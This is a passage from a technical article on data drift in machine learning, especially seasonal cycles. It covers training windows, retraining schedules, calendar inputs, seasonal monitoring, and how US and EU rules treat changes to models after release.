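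A model needs at least a full year of data to learn an irregular annual pattern, but a shorter training window works better when the data drift. In the example above, extending the window from 232 days to a year adds only about 0.4 points to the error. If the data changed ten times as fast, the best window would be 50 days, with an excess error of 15 points. Using a full year of data would then raise the excess error to about 40 points.

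Developers don't have to choose between using an old example fully and discarding it, because they can give older examples less weight. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) split the excess error of such a model into a learning error and a drift error. The learning error depends on the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

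where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With 100 equally weighted examples, the effective sample size is 100. If the newest ten share half the weight and the other 90 share the rest, it falls to 36. Favouring recent data therefore has a cost, which is worth paying only if those data really are more like the future.

Baranovski compared three ways of using cross-validation to choose between models. This procedure trains each candidate model on one stretch of time, tests it on the next, repeats this along the record and combines the scores. The three versions weighted all the tests equally, used only the latest test, or gave older tests gradually less weight.

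In fifty years of data on American earnings, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. Weighting all tests equally was slow to pick up this lasting change. Using only the latest test worked best with large samples and worst with small ones. In sixteen years of data on American flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Using only the latest test meant following each change just as it was about to end. Weighting all tests equally did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Giving older tests gradually less weight was never the worst of the three methods.

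Neither fixed rule takes the time of year into account. When a cycle repeats every year, a test from last July may be a better guide to this July than a test from last month.

In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) calculated how much reusing such old data could help. Their program tracks an average that jumps between $M$ recurring levels, with $S$ jumps over $T$ observations. Its total error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$ if it starts afresh after every jump, but to $\sqrt{MT}$ if it recognizes each level and pools all the earlier data from it. With four seasonal levels and about 40 jumps over ten years, perfect reuse would cut the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{40/4} \approx 3.2$.

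In practice, the program has to detect the jumps itself. If it notices the end of winter late, its stored winter data include some spring days, and every later use of those data repeats the error. Gafni and colleagues found that reusing more data helps up to a point and then does harm, so they limit how often the program can use each stored block. Their analysis assumes that the levels return exactly. With a trend, they would not, and each stored winter would match the current one less well over time.

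### Counting the wrong decisions

If a model makes $n$ decisions a day and its error rate was $R_0$ when it was new, the number of extra mistakes over $T$ days is

$$H = n \int_0^T (R_t - R_0)\,dt.$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a change in the data raises its error rate by 5 percentage points overnight. If engineers correct the fault after 10 days, the model will have made $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 500$ extra mistakes.

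In the second case, a trend adds 0.02 points to the error rate each day, and nobody notices for a year. The error would grow this fast in the 20-examples-a-day clinic above if all the movement in its data turned into mistakes. The number of extra mistakes per day grows by 0.2 each day, so the total over the year is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 365^2 \approx 13{,}300$. That is over 26 times as many as the jump caused, although the error rate never rises more than 7.3 points above its starting level.

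In the third case, the error rate rises smoothly to 5 points above normal and falls back over half of each year. The average excess during those 182.5 days is $5 \times 2/\pi \approx 3.2$ points, which adds up to about 5,800 extra mistakes a year, or 17,400 by the end of the third year.

These totals differ largely because the faults last for different lengths of time. The next table shows the extra mistakes if engineers correct each fault the same number of days after it begins.

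| Corrected after | Jump of 5 points | Trend of 0.02 points a day | Seasonal excess peaking at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 500 | 10 | 43 |
| 100 days | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| 1 year | 18,300 | 13,300 | 5,800 |

The jump is the most harmful of the three at each of these response times. If nobody corrected either fault, the trend would overtake the jump after 500 days. In practice, the trend can do more damage sooner than that, because it is likely to stay uncorrected for much longer when nobody can see where it began. Doubling the time taken to correct a fault doubles the number of extra mistakes from a jump but quadruples the number from a steady trend.

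### How a British expert group rates drift

The UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, hosted an expert group on drift in medical AI. The group's consensus, by Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, appeared in April 2026. It recommends judging drift by four characteristics:

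- **Velocity** is the rate and direction of change. Gradual drift might take 5 to 10 years, and abrupt drift days or weeks.
- **Magnitude** has no universal unit. It could be a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose treatment would differ.
- **Cause** covers changes in patients, medical practice, measurement or the recording of outcomes.
- **Impact** includes harm to patients, legal duties, fairness between groups and the effect on hospitals' work.

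The group suggests that slow drift, for example from an ageing population, may carry a lower risk and may not require immediate retraining if performance stays within preset limits. For small, gradual changes, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. Sudden drift can exceed the limits before anyone has time to respond, so it may justify suspending a model at once.

This is a sound way to decide which problem needs attention first, but it can underestimate the total harm. Suppose monitoring raises an alarm when the error rate is $E$ above its original level, and a trend raises the error rate by $v$ a day. The number of extra mistakes before the alarm is

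$$H = \frac{nE^2}{2v}.$$

With a limit of 5 points and the trend of 0.02 points a day, the alarm comes after 250 days and 6,250 extra mistakes. If the trend is half as fast, it comes after 500 days and 12,500 extra mistakes. The average excess risk per patient before the alarm is 2.5 points in both cases, but the slower trend affects twice as many patients.

Rotalinti and colleagues partly allow for this by warning that small changes can matter when the stakes are high, and that the consequences of drift may appear only after a delay. But their illustration of drift over time includes only sudden, gradual and low-level drift, and each intervention returns the drift to zero. A seasonal cycle doesn't follow this pattern, because a correction made for July can cause errors in January. Multiplying the number of patients affected per day by the expected time until correction would account for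 both slow and recurring faults.

### When more people cross the threshold

The expert group also points out that a change in inputs alone can alter how many people receive treatment, even if the model stays well calibrated and ranks patients as well as before. Suppose a clinic has 300 patients, with 100 each at predicted risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent, and treats everyone above 15 percent. As the local population ages, the three groups change to 60, 90 and 150 patients. The clinic now treats 150 people instead of 100, although every predicted risk is still correct.

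None of the extra treatments is a mistake under the clinic's rule. But the clinic may not have enough staff or medicine for them, and the rule may have been sensible only for the original number of patients. A large change in the number of people above the threshold is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

Rotalinti and colleagues describe a case in which a similar signal did reveal a fault. A software update to mammography machines changed the images they produced, and an unchanged AI system for breast cancer screening then recalled three times as many women for further tests. The women had not changed, so the extra recalls were very probably errors. Distinguishing this case from that of the ageing population requires finding the cause, and several causes often act together. The expert group considers determining how much each one contributes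 to a model's decline an unsolved problem.

### A network model left alone for 20 months

Koumar and colleagues used their records of Czech network traffic to measure directly how fast a model can go out of date. They chose 40 series with few gaps, 20 from institutions and 20 from individual addresses, and trained a seasonal forecasting model on the first year. They tested it on the following 20 months without retraining. For comparison, they retrained the same kind of model every 30 days on the latest year of data.

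They scored the forecasts with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). For a single forecast $f$ of a true value $a$, the percentage error is

$$200\% \times \frac{|f - a|}{|f| + |a|},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and SMAPE is the average over all the forecasts. The score runs from 0 to 200 percent. A forecast of three times the true value scores 100 percent, and so does a forecast of one third of it.

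The untouched model's median SMAPE rose from 25.5 to 123.9 percent, while the retrained model's stayed near 29.5 percent. If every forecast were wrong by the same factor, the untouched model would have been off by a factor of about 1.3 at the start and 4.3 at the end.

Koumar and colleagues put the decline at about 11.3 points per quarter but do not explain how they calculated this. The end points imply a faster rate of about 14.8 points per quarter (98.4 points over 20 months). The two rates may differ because the error rose faster early on. The untouched model's error passed one and a half times the "fresh baseline" after about 2.3 months. If that baseline is the retrained model's 29.5 percent, the error had already risen by almost 19 points, or about 24 points per quarter. If the baseline is 25.5 percent, the rate is about 17 points per quarter.

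Either way, the error rose faster at first than on average, so it must have risen more slowly later. A straight line fitted to such a curve is usually less steep than a line between its end points. The 11.3 figure is therefore probably the slope of a fitted line, and it understates how quickly the error rose in the first few months.

The same data also give a rough measure of the extent of change. For 3,541 of the monitored series, the researchers compared daily values in the first and second years using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two years in the share of days below any given value. Total variation distance is the largest difference across all possible groups of values, including these, so it must be at least as large. For the number of connections, the median statistic was 0.25. Chance raises the statistic slightly, but the typical series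 still changed a lot in one year, while total traffic on the network grew by only about 5 percent a year.

These figures describe one kind of model on one network. Koumar and colleagues measured forecast errors but did not count the false security alarms or missed attacks the untouched model would have caused.

### Estimating a model's shelf life

Before organizations start using a model, they would benefit from knowing how long it will last. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate this for cybersecurity systems. They recommend dividing a dataset into segments and testing how much performance changes over time. The results give a data decay rate, which an organization can use to estimate the model's shelf life, the time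 until it needs complete retraining. The researchers also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check for drift.

Suppose a malware detector misses 4 percent of malicious files when it is new, and in tests on later segments of data, this share grows by half a percentage point a month. If the organization can accept missing up to 7 percent, the detector's shelf life is six months.

In a study of network intrusion and malware detection, Steier and colleagues found that the age of the training data mattered as well as its quality. If only recent data is useful, there is less data to train on, which limits how well the model can perform. Choosing a training window involves the same trade-off.

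A single decay rate can give the wrong shelf life when a model's accuracy declines unevenly. At the average rate of 11.3 points per quarter, the Czech model's SMAPE would have taken about five months to rise from 25.5 percent to one and a half times the retrained model's level. It took about 2.3 months, so an organization relying on the average rate would have used the model for more than twice as long as intended.

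Under a seasonal cycle, a model can become too inaccurate to use and later become usable again. If the town where electricity use follows a smooth wave can accept an error of 10 units, the model fitted to a single January is good enough until March, too inaccurate from then until November, and good enough again through the following winter. A segment test would show rapid decay if it compared January with July, but none if it compared January with the next January.

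## Retraining, model design and monitoring that follow the calendar

Retraining an out-of-date model on the latest data usually helps when there is a trend, because those data are the most like the present. With a seasonal cycle, however, data from three months ago can be less like the present than data from a year ago, and retraining on them can increase errors.

### Why recent data can mislead

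Let a quantity swing around its average with amplitude $A$ and period $P$, so that $y_t = A\sin(2\pi t/P)$. A model that predicts the level seen $L$ months earlier has an error (prediction minus outcome) of

$$A\sin\frac{2\pi (t-L)}{P} - A\sin\frac{2\pi t}{P} = -2A\sin\frac{\pi L}{P}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{P}-\frac{\pi L}{P}\right).$$

The cosine runs between −1 and 1 during the year, so the error has amplitude $2A|\sin(\pi L/P)|$. A model that ignores the season and always predicts the average has an error of amplitude $A$. The two amplitudes are equal when $\sin(\pi L/P)$ is ½, which first happens at $L = P/6$, or two months for an annual cycle. Between two and ten months, predicting from old levels is less accurate than predicting the average. At twelve months the error returns to zero.

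The town whose electricity use follows a smooth wave between 100 and 140 units a day has an amplitude of 20.

| Age of the level that the model repeats | Largest error during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.4 |
| 2 months | 20 |
| 3 months | 28.3 |
| 6 months | 40 |
| 10 months | 20 |
| 12 months | 0 |

A developer who retrains every quarter would normally average over the whole quarter. Averaging an annual wave of amplitude $A$ over three months shrinks its swing to about 0.90 of its size. The average is also centered three months, or a quarter of a cycle, before the middle of the next quarter, so the error there can reach $A\sqrt{1 + 0.90^2} \approx 1.35A$, or 27 units in this town, whereas a forecast of 120 units every day would never be off by more than 20.

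The lag $L$ includes every delay between an event and the use of a model trained on it. If outcomes take a month to arrive and a hospital retrains monthly, the newest case in the training data is a month old when the model enters service and reaches two months, the break-even lag for an annual cycle, by the time the next model replaces it.

The calculation describes a model with no other information about the season. Inputs such as today's temperature can supply much of what is missing.

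### Windows that cover whole cycles

A twelve-month training window contains every season once, so no season counts too heavily, but an 18-month window includes some seasons twice. In the clinic where influenza accounts for 30, 10, 2 and 10 percent of patients in successive seasons, 18 months of data starting in winter contain two winters and only one summer. Influenza's average share in those data is 15.3 percent, compared with 13 percent for a full year.

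Even with a full year of data, a model needs an input that indicates the time of year, as the Czech network forecasts showed.

Long windows also lag behind a trend. The months in a twelve-month window are 6.5 months old on average, so if use grows by one unit a month, the window's average is 6.5 units too low. With a two-year window, it is 12.5 units too low. Whether the extra history is worth the added error depends on the data, as the medical comparisons of recent windows with full histories showed.

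### Calendar inputs

Adding the month number is the simplest way to give a model the time of year, but it makes December (12) and January (1) look further apart than any other two months. Developers avoid this by placing the year on a circle with two inputs, $\sin(2\pi m/12)$ and $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ for month $m$. Adding waves that repeat two, three or more times a year lets the model represent less regular patterns.

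Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, tested this idea on neural networks that work with tables of data. They looked inside an ordinary network trained on home-insurance data that had a trend, a yearly cycle and a weekly cycle. The network's internal representation distinguished weekdays from weekends but had lost the trend and the yearly cycle. They then added sines and cosines with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods, and an optional trend term, and compared this with other ways of supplying the date. The table shows the average change for three types of network, relative to the same networks without the date.

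| How the network received the date | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| One running number | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute and second | −0.39% |
| A general-purpose learned encoding | +0.25% |
| Sines and cosines | +0.54% |

The gain is small and uneven. The simplest network improved by 1.31 percent and another by 0.01 percent. Separate fields for year, month and day made all three networks worse. One likely reason is that the year in the test period is often absent from the training data.

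In the same study, moving the training data closer to the test period helped about three times as much as the calendar inputs, with an average gain of 1.62 percent. Developers often set aside their newest data to choose between versions of a model, but Cai and Ye suggest training on that data and using older data for the choice. The benefit of newer data is consistent with the lag calculation, because their networks had many other inputs and did not simply repeat a recent level.

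In a follow-up, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), Cai and Ye argue that the meaning of an input can change with time. A salary that was high ten years ago may be average now, and 15 °C is warm for January but cool for July. Their method adjusts each input $x$ before the model uses it:

$$\tilde x = \gamma(t)\cdot \mathrm{YJ}(x;\lambda(t)) + \beta(t).$$

$\beta$ shifts the values, $\gamma$ stretches them, and $\lambda$ controls the Yeo–Johnson transformation, a standard formula that makes a lopsided distribution more symmetric. A small network calculates all three from the date. The researchers also acknowledge that their earlier date inputs were too coarse to capture fine changes over time. The newer method still estimates adjustments for future dates from past ones, so it can't prepare a model for a season missing from its training data.

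All calendar inputs share that limit, and with less than a year of data they can make forecasts worse, as they did for the Czech network. The calendar is also only a rough guide to events whose dates change from year to year. Easter can fall between 22 March and 25 April, and a cold spell can arrive weeks early.

### Starting from the same month last year

Another approach is to predict that this July will be like last July. This removes a repeating season of any shape, without sines or cosines. Under a trend of one unit a month, the forecast would always be 12 units too low, but adding the latest year-on-year change corrects that:

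$$\hat y_t = y_{t-12} + (y_{t-1} - y_{t-13}).$$

If demand is the sum of a steady trend and a seasonal pattern that repeats exactly, this forecast is perfect. Real data also contain noise, and the forecast includes the noise from three past months. If each month's noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error is $2\sigma$, twice what it would be if the developer knew the trend and seasonal pattern exactly.

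Unusual events also distort later forecasts. If a power cut lowers April's figure by 30 units, the formula predicts 30 units too few for both May and the following April, and 30 too many for the following May. Averaging several past years reduces these errors but requires several years of data.

### Separate and stored models

A developer can also train a separate model for each season. This helps when the relation between inputs and outcome differs too much between seasons for one model to represent. But each of four seasonal models learns from only a quarter of the data, which roughly doubles its error due to chance.

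When conditions return without fixed dates, the program has to recognize them. *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, a survey by Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of recurrence: periodic, such as the seasons; semi-periodic, in which only some conditions return regularly; and random. Most of the methods it covers keep a pool of earlier models. After a change, some compare the new inputs with stored samples, and others check which old model predicts the latest cases best. A few estimate when the next change is due, for example from the average time between past changes.

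The survey also describes conditions that return only in part, and others that return slightly altered each time, as happens whenever a trend and a season act together. Tests on artificial data can overstate how well methods for handling recurring conditions work. The Concept Profiling Framework, for example, worked very well on artificial data with clear recurrences but did not beat an older method on real data.

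Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, calculated when storing the past is worthwhile. They used a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that makes predictions from a set of labelled examples without changing its own parameters. When an old condition returns, the program can either restore the examples it saved last time or collect new ones. The benefit of restoring them is roughly

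$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\max\left(0,\; a_{\text{stored}} - a_j\right),$$

where $J$ is the number of batches of data before conditions change again, $a_{\text{stored}}$ is the accuracy with the saved examples, and $a_j$ is the accuracy after relearning from $j$ new batches.

For example, saved examples might give 90 percent accuracy throughout a season, while relearning gives 60, 75, 85 and then 90 percent after the first four batches. Relearning's shortfalls add up to 50 percentage points. Using saved examples therefore raises average accuracy by 5 points if the season lasts ten batches, but by only 1.25 points if it lasts 40. Stored models are most useful for conditions that are hard to learn and don't last long.

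The experiments support this. On artificial data with hard-to-learn conditions, the method was up to 8.5 points more accurate than one that started afresh after each detected change. With easy-to-learn conditions, the difference was 0.1 points. The method beat training on only the latest 1,000 examples on 24 of 29 real datasets, but by only 0.58 points on average. One of its largest gains, 4.7 points, came on a dataset with a daily cycle.

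A longer window is a strong alternative. A window of the latest 3,000 examples needed about 2.5 times less computation and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 datasets. The method with stored examples still had higher average accuracy, by 0.31 points, because it did much better on a few datasets that changed sharply.

Stored seasons also need accurate boundaries. On eight artificial datasets, storing examples in fixed blocks gave a gain of 3.1 points when the blocks matched the changes, but a loss of 3.7 points when the changes came 200 examples into the blocks, so that each block mixed two conditions. A stored "winter" that always starts on 1 December could also mix two conditions in a year when winter comes late.

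### What retraining costs and saves

Retraining uses computing time, staff time and often a new round of checks. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh this against the cost of mistakes. If each retraining costs $c$, each mistake costs $e$, and the model makes $N$ predictions per period, the total cost over $T$ periods is

$$c \times (\text{number of retrainings}) + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t,$$

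where $R_t$ is the error rate of the model in use. The best schedule is the one with the lowest total.

When a trend is steady, the best retraining interval is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the number of extra mistakes per day grew by 0.2 each day. If the model is retrained every $D$ days, it makes an average of $0.1D$ extra mistakes a day. If one retraining costs as much as 1,000 mistakes, it adds the equivalent of $1{,}000/D$ mistakes a day. The total is smallest at $D = 100$ days. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would only double, to 200 days.

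Under a seasonal cycle, no single retraining interval is always best, because the benefit of retraining depends on the date and on which past data the new model uses. Regol and colleagues forecast future error rates from a few past models and retrain when the forecast justifies the cost. Their forecasts use the time between training and use, and measures of how much the data have changed. In a simple linear forecast, time alone can't make the predicted error rate rise for six months and then fall back, so the forecast could follow the season only through the measures of data change.

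They also find that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. A detector signals that the data have changed but doesn't account for the cost of retraining.

### Fixed schedules and drift triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The first retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the recent error rate passed a limit, and the third when ADWIN, a drift detector, found that the error rates in two parts of the recent record differed too much. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows percentage accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

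| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error limit | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Drift detector | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule did best for sudden and gradual changes. The error limit often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before the real change, while the detector usually missed gradual changes. The triggers did slightly better for recurring changes, but the difference could be due to chance.

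Fixed schedules probably did poorly under recurring change more because of their timing than because of a general weakness in schedules. Conditions switched every 1,000 cases, and ten evenly spaced retrainings in a run of 10,000 cases would also fall every 1,000. Each new model would then be trained on the condition that had just ended and be out of date almost at once. That lag of half a cycle is the worst case in the lag calculation. A schedule that retrained some time after each switch, or one that reused earlier models, might have done much better, but Dasari did not test either.

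Delays can also waste retrainings. When a retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the program skipped every other retraining. In separate runs where the model also made a small update after every case, the choice of policy made no practical difference. But every outcome in the simulation arrived immediately, which is rarely true in lending or medicine.

The Dutch bank ING has tested triggers on its own computers. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied the models ING uses to forecast how much processor time and memory its machines will need over the next two weeks. They used 16 series from eight machines, recorded from February to November 2023. They trained each model on the first eight weeks and tuned it on the next two.

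Even without retraining, the error did not rise gradually in most of the 16 series. It did for memory use on five machines. Some other series had temporary jumps in error, and on one machine the error rose sharply in the first weeks, then fell as old conditions returned.

The researchers then compared the bank's monthly retraining with retraining only after a drift detector raised an alarm. The detector compared an eight-week reference window with a two-week current window. Both windows cover whole numbers of weeks, so a regular weekly pattern would largely cancel out.

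The triggered models were retrained 50 to 67 percent less often. Their error was lower than with monthly retraining in seven series, higher in eight and the same in one. Most differences were small, but on Machine 3, where changes were short and sudden, the error was 5.7 percent higher for processor time and 19.2 percent higher for memory. After each alarm, the detector raises no further alarms while it collects a new reference window, so it can miss a second change that follows soon after. The researchers suggest monthly retraining for series with short, sudden changes and triggered retraining for the rest.

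The study is good evidence that monthly retraining is often unnecessary within a year. It can't show how the models would handle an annual cycle, because the data cover only nine months. They also stop before December, when a bank's workload may be unusual.

A larger test on shop sales covered a full year. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each model learned from all the series in a dataset at once and also received calendar inputs. The daily series had at least two years of data and the weekly series at least three.

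For most models, going a year without retraining raised the error of the sales forecasts by less than 5 percent. Estimates of the range in which sales would fall got worse by up to about 6 percent. Retraining every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75 percent. Zanotti estimates that a retailer the size of Walmart would spend about $750,000 on weekly retraining with daily data, and about $250,000 if it trained only once. A related study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that retraining less often did not make such models' forecasts less stable.

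In the Czech network, by contrast, the error of a model that was not retrained rose almost fivefold in 20 months. Zanotti explains that demand in the two sales datasets had no strong trend or drift. The sales models were also trained on at least two annual cycles, while the Czech model was trained on one. So rare retraining seems safe when the training data covers the seasonal cycle well and little else is changing. A developer can check the seasonal coverage in advance, but has to keep monitoring to confirm that other conditions are stable.

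### Adjusting a model instead of replacing it

When a season changes only how common an outcome is, recalibration can be enough. In the influenza example, lowering the January model's intercept by 3.04 corrects its July prediction for fever and cough from 56 to 5.8 percent. The adjustment is the difference in log-odds between a 30 percent and a 2 percent share of patients. A clinic could use data from earlier years to set an intercept for each month, but these would fail if the epidemic came early or the symptoms changed.

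*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) points out that full retraining discards what the old model learned, can fit chance patterns in a small recent sample, and may do no better than recalibration.

Davis and colleagues also warn about retraining on outcomes that the model has influenced. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40 percent risk of infection for a group of patients, and doctors treat everyone above 30 percent. Treatment halves the risk, so the records show infections in 20 percent of the group. A model retrained on those records predicts 20 percent, the doctors stop treating the group, and the true risk returns to 40 percent. Adding treatment as an input can help, but they consider the problem unsolved.

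### Monitoring by season

Monitoring can use the same comparisons as a good forecast, and a team needs two of them. Comparing this July with earlier Julys, as the Czech researchers did with Christmas, shows whether results for that season are getting worse. Comparing whole years shows a trend more clearly.

An open-source program called dashi shows how this can work in practice. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe a program that divides a dataset into periods, such as months, and measures the distance between every pair. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of

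$$\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions in two periods and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The program then draws each period as a point, placing similar periods close together.

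For the clinic's influenza shares, the distance is 0.35 between winter and summer, 0.22 between winter and spring, and 0.15 between spring and summer. Spring and autumn have the same share, so their distance is 0 and they would share a point on the plot. The four seasons would lie almost on a line, and later years would repeat the same points. A trend would instead move each year's points further from the first year's.

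The researchers applied dashi to 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. They first used a language model to convert the dispatchers' written notes into numbers. Warm and cold months separated clearly in the resulting plot, which was based only on the wording of the notes. The plot also showed an abrupt change at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and how it stored information.

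A second part of dashi trains models on different periods and tests each one on every period. The models for the emergency calls predicted whether a case was life-threatening. Every model did unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years it was trained on. The researchers attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which left a narrower and easier mix of emergencies. A model's score can therefore rise or fall because the cases are easier or harder, and comparing several models on the same period helps reveal this. The test used yearly periods, so it can't show whether the models did worse in summer or winter.

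For seasonal data, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend balanced samples from all seasons, calendar inputs where they make clinical sense, and separate performance figures for each season. If a model keeps getting worse at the same time of year, they suggest recalibrating it by season, changing the monitoring limits, or adding seasonal models. They present this as general advice and did not test whether it reduces errors.

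The program's built-in scores include AUROC and accuracy, but users must add their own calibration checks to catch seasonal errors that don't change how cases are ranked.

Separate figures for each season are also less precise. If a clinic has 100 cases a month and a model's error rate doubles from 3 percent in one July to 6 percent in the next, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, almost as large as the 3-point difference. Combining June, July and August in each year reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. The evidence would still be weak, and a small clinic may need to pool data with others.

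A model's errors may also come from a group of patients rather than a season. Davis and colleagues tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136. The hospital had begun using the model for a much wider group of patients, and the figure for the original group was 22. Someone who saw only the monthly totals might have looked for a seasonal cause.

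### When outcomes arrive late

Delayed outcomes harm a seasonal correction less than they harm a trend correction. If outcomes take six months to arrive, a developer preparing for July already has last July's complete results, which a same-month comparison needs. But the latest measurement of the trend is from January, so the developer can't see any change in direction since then. If outcomes take more than a year, the newest usable July is two years old, and an uncorrected trend has had twice as long to build up.

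This delay affects monitoring more than retraining, because a hospital with such a delay doesn't learn July's error rate until the following January. Until then, it can compare July's inputs and alerts with those of earlier Julys, though this would miss pure concept drift. It could also pay experts to determine the outcome early for a random sample of cases. Experts can't do this when the outcome hasn't happened yet, as with a loan that may default next year.

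In a season that the training data didn't cover, the safest choice until the results arrive may be to let the model abstain, as the Indian cotton app did with doubtful photographs. People then have to make those decisions, possibly at the busiest time of year.

### Legal duties after release

American and European laws address changes and monitoring after release, but leave the treatment of seasons largely to a model's maker.

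In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects.

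A maker could use such a plan to schedule yearly retraining and set separate tests for each season. However, the plans are voluntary, and Section 515C does not mention seasons or the period that training data should cover.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, which include many used in lending and medicine. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 10 requires training data to be sufficiently representative and to suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Article 10 doesn't mention seasons or set a minimum time span, but a regulator could argue that data from a single summer do not represent a system's use all year.

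Under the 2024 text of the Act, the duties start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so providers need to check the version in force. The British expert group's advice on rating drift is a consensus statement and does not itself create legal duties.
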